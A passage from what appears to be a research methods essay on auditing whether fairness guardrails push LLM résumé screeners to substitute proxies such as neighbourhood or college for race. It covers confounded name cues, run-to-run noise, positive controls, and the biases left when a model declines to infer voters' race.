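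Kaplan also found that step-by-step reasoning can hide a change. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B answered almost as if it had learned only correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A guardrail might likewise make a model rely more on proxies only when it answers without reasoning first, as it may when an employer wants to screen thousands of applications cheaply. The experiment should therefore test the model with reasoning on and off, with separate results for each.

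Kaplan tested two small models and trained them on deliberately bad advice, so it is uncertain whether an ordinary fairness guardrail would produce the same pattern. But the extra runs are a small burden compared with the mistake of approving a guardrail in one setting and using it in the other.

### Cues that carry more than race

A distinctively Black name is a poor way to state race in this experiment. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues tested the assumption that such names differ only in perceived race. Their five studies, with between 1,004 and 5,631 participants, found that the names also signal class. Morla and colleagues checked the names in their own audit and likewise found that impressions of a person's class varied with the race the name suggested. If a guardrail reduced the effect of such a name, nobody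 could tell whether the model had stopped using race or class.

Stating race directly avoids most of this. The researcher can replace the name with an applicant number and list race in a short section of personal details, as Wang, Shen and Thaler did. Few real résumés have such a section, and a model may recognise an artificial file as a test of discrimination. A smaller set of résumés with names would show whether the main result holds for more natural files, though it could not separate the effect of race from that of class.

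Proxies need a similar check because every college or hobby also conveys information other than race. The experiment should include several proxies that reveal race to different degrees. If substitution comes from inferring race, it should grow with the difference in group share, as in the yardstick above. When the guardrail removes a 6-point attribute effect, the effect of a proxy with a difference of 0.5 should grow by 3 points, and that of a proxy with a difference of 0.1 by only 0.6. Detecting a 0.6-point change would take 25 times as many résumés as detecting a 3-point change, so weak proxies are useful mainly when their results are pooled.

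At least one field should have no link to race, such as a preference for morning or evening shifts. If the guardrail increases this field's effect as much as the college's, it has made the model respond more strongly to small details in general. Subtracting the increase for this field from the increase for the college gives a better estimate of substitution.

### Order, format and repeated runs

The format of a question can affect a model's answers as much as the group cue does. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who compared models' hiring, lending and triage decisions on files that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Asking models to rate people instead of ranking them had about as large an effect as changing the names.

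The experiment should use the format employers use and keep it the same throughout. If the model chooses between two applicants, every pair should appear in both orders. If it judges one résumé at a time, the researcher can vary whether the prompt offers "yes" or "no" first. The fields should also match those in real files. In one set of tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Wu and Xiao found that auditing a model under different field names understated the proxy effect by about eight points.

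Repeated runs show how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Wu and Xiao asked a later DeepSeek model each question 20 times at the ordinary temperature and once at zero. The 20 runs gave proxy effects about six points lower, a difference twice as large as the substitution in the invented case. Kaplan recommends a null test, which treats two sets of answers from one unchanged model as if they came from two models. Here, both sets would come from the copy without the guardrail, and the estimate of substitution should be close to zero.

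Group differences and noise have to be measured in the same way. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the range of scores across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which they interpreted as substantial bias. But the range of six random numbers averages about 2.25 times the range of two, even when all come from the same distribution, so the method produced nearly all of the apparent bias.

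A corrected analysis of 7,909 decisions by four models showed small but consistent differences between groups in four of the hiring conditions. The differences were 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation of the noise between repeated calls, and white men's names scored lowest. Effects that small can be real, but a single run of a few hundred résumés would probably miss them.

### Recoverability, planted effects and a predictive reference

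A recoverability check tests whether the model could have inferred the group at all. After the hiring decisions, a fresh copy of the model without the guardrail reads each résumé that does not state race and estimates the chance that the applicant belongs to the group. The copy should not have the guardrail because a model with it may decline to answer and still use what it has inferred. The estimates also show what the model believes, which affects how large full substitution would be. If the model puts the chance at 90% in the neighbourhood and 25% elsewhere, full substitution would be 3.9 points, not 3.

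Testing fields against a fixed threshold, as Sharma does in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, could give false reassurance. Living in the invented neighbourhood only triples the odds of membership, from even to three to one. Under Sharma's example threshold of 19, the field would not count as a proxy, even though all of the substitution in the invented case happens through it. The threshold may suit companies deciding which fields to review, but a researcher needs the full range of values.

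If the experiment finds no substitution, a positive control shows whether it could have found any. Morla and colleagues planted a large known bias and recovered it, which rules out a completely insensitive test but does not show that the test could detect a 3-point effect. Kaplan's method of known doses is more informative. The researcher could fine-tune further copies on invented hiring decisions, with none, a quarter or half of them penalising the neighbourhood, and check that the measured proxy effect rises with that share.

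Even a clear rise in the proxy effect might be justified, because a proxy can be relevant to the job. A regression fitted to the same evidence the model receives, like Wu and Xiao's predictive reference, shows how much weight the proxy should get. The experiment needs two versions of this regression, one with race as an input and one without. If group membership predicted worse performance, the regression would also give the neighbourhood more weight when race was removed. The model's substitution would then be statistically accurate, though it might still be unfair or illegal. If membership predicted nothing once the other fields were known, removing race would not change the neighbourhood's weight in the regression, and the model's extra 3 points would be an error.

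The simplest way to know the right answer is to invent the employees and the rule that determines how well they perform, then give the model some of those employees as examples. Real performance records would be more persuasive, but managers' ratings may be biased, and employers have no ratings for the people they rejected. An experiment could use invented records to test for substitution, then real ones to see whether the weights look sensible for an actual job.

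### Group labels in real files

Researchers can measure substitution without knowing anyone's real race, because they set the proxy themselves and compare the model's answers. To measure the group gap in invented files, they need an estimate of how often each group has the proxy, which a census may provide. In an employer's real files, they need each applicant's group, which many employers do not know.

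If an auditor asks a language model to infer the missing labels from names, a guardrail can interfere with this step too. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the names of 17,998 North Carolina voters who had described themselves as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The model labelled only 50.5% of them, explicitly refused for about 21% and answered "Unknown" for about 29%.

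| | Share of voters labelled | Correct among those labelled |
|---|---|---|
| **White** | 32.5% | 93.9% |
| **Black** | 25.0% | 67.2% |
| **Hispanic** | 81.8% | 94.4% |
| **Asian** | 70.6% | 88.9% |

Overall, 89.3% of Haiku's labels were correct, compared with 78.5% for pyethnicity, an older program trained on voter files, but Haiku had mostly skipped the hard names. On the voters that both labelled, pyethnicity was right slightly more often. When pyethnicity labelled only the half it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.1%.

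The missing labels distorted a comparison between groups. In the full sample, which also included voters of other races, white voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters. Haiku's labels overstated that difference by 6.0 years, giving a gap of about 10.3 years. Pipal and colleagues attribute 4.4 of the 6.0 years to which voters Haiku left unlabeled, and the rest to wrong labels. The Black voters it marked "Unknown" had an average age of 55.0, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, so those it did label were younger on average than Black voters overall.

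The same thing could happen in a hiring audit. If older applicants have more experience and get more interviews, a model that leaves older Black applicants unlabelled will make the racial gap in interviews look wider than it is. Weighting the labelled applicants to match the racial mix of the whole pool would not help, because the unlabelled applicants differ from labelled applicants of the same race.

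Whether safety training caused this distortion is less clear. Almost all of the selection came from "Unknown" answers, which may reflect real uncertainty about a name, and the explicit refusals were for younger Black voters. Pipal and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the effect of uncertainty from that of safety training. Other results suggest that a guardrail played some role. Adding each voter's county, which makes race easier to guess, lowered the share that Haiku labelled from 53.8% to 31.1%. Asking for "ethnic or cultural background" instead of race reduced the share to 1% in a test on 200 names. A prompt that presented the task as academic research raised it from 50% to 82%, but accuracy fell from 80% to 61%.

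Filling in missing labels with another tool solves only part of the problem. When Pipal and colleagues used pyethnicity for the voters Haiku had skipped, the error in the age gap almost disappeared. But the estimated racial gap in Democratic registration was 26.2 points below the true 52.9, compared with 19.1 points below for Haiku alone. Wrong labels mix the groups, which tends to shrink the measured differences between them. If one in ten people in each of two labelled groups belonged to the other, and the errors were otherwise random, a true gap of 3.5 points would appear as 2.8.

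The best estimate of the registration gap, 54.1 points, came from BIRDiE, a statistical method that combines surnames and addresses with the outcome itself. BIRDiE assumes that the outcome does not depend on a person's name once race and address are known. That may be reasonable for party registration, but it could fail for a hiring model that receives names, because the names could directly affect its decisions. The method is therefore safer for auditing a model that receives redacted files.

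The auditor can avoid both model refusals and guessed labels by asking applicants to report their own race and withholding the answers from the screening model. Some applicants will decline to answer, so the auditor still needs to check whether they differ from those who do. A smaller sample with reliable labels may be more useful than a complete one with inferred labels.

### Which result would support which answer

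The four answers predict different patterns once all of these measurements are in place.

| | Result that would support it | Check that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| **Substitution** | The proxy effect grows when the guardrail is on, and grows most for proxies that reveal most about race | Showing the skills score reduces the growth, and fields unrelated to race do not change |
| **Real blinding** | Instructions leave an effect of race or its proxies, while thorough redaction removes both that effect and the model's ability to infer race | Decisions on the redacted files still predict performance well |
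| **Awareness** | Without the guardrail, stating race brings the weight on proxies closer to the predictive reference | Hiding race makes errors larger for one group than for the other |
| **No shift** | The proxy effect stays within the chosen margin, whether the guardrail is on or off and whether or not the file states race | The experiment detects a planted effect of the same size as the margin |

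Under either substitution or awareness, the college could matter more when the file leaves race out, so telling the two apart requires files that state race. In those files, turning the guardrail on should increase the college's effect if the model substitutes the college for race, and reduce it if Sun and colleagues are right about safeguards.

An instruction might cause substitution in a model that shows no shift after redaction, so the researcher should fill in the table separately for each guardrail. A guardrail might also make the model give less weight to everything, including the skills score. The proxy effect would then shrink and the guardrail would appear to work, although the model had only become worse at telling good applicants from bad ones.
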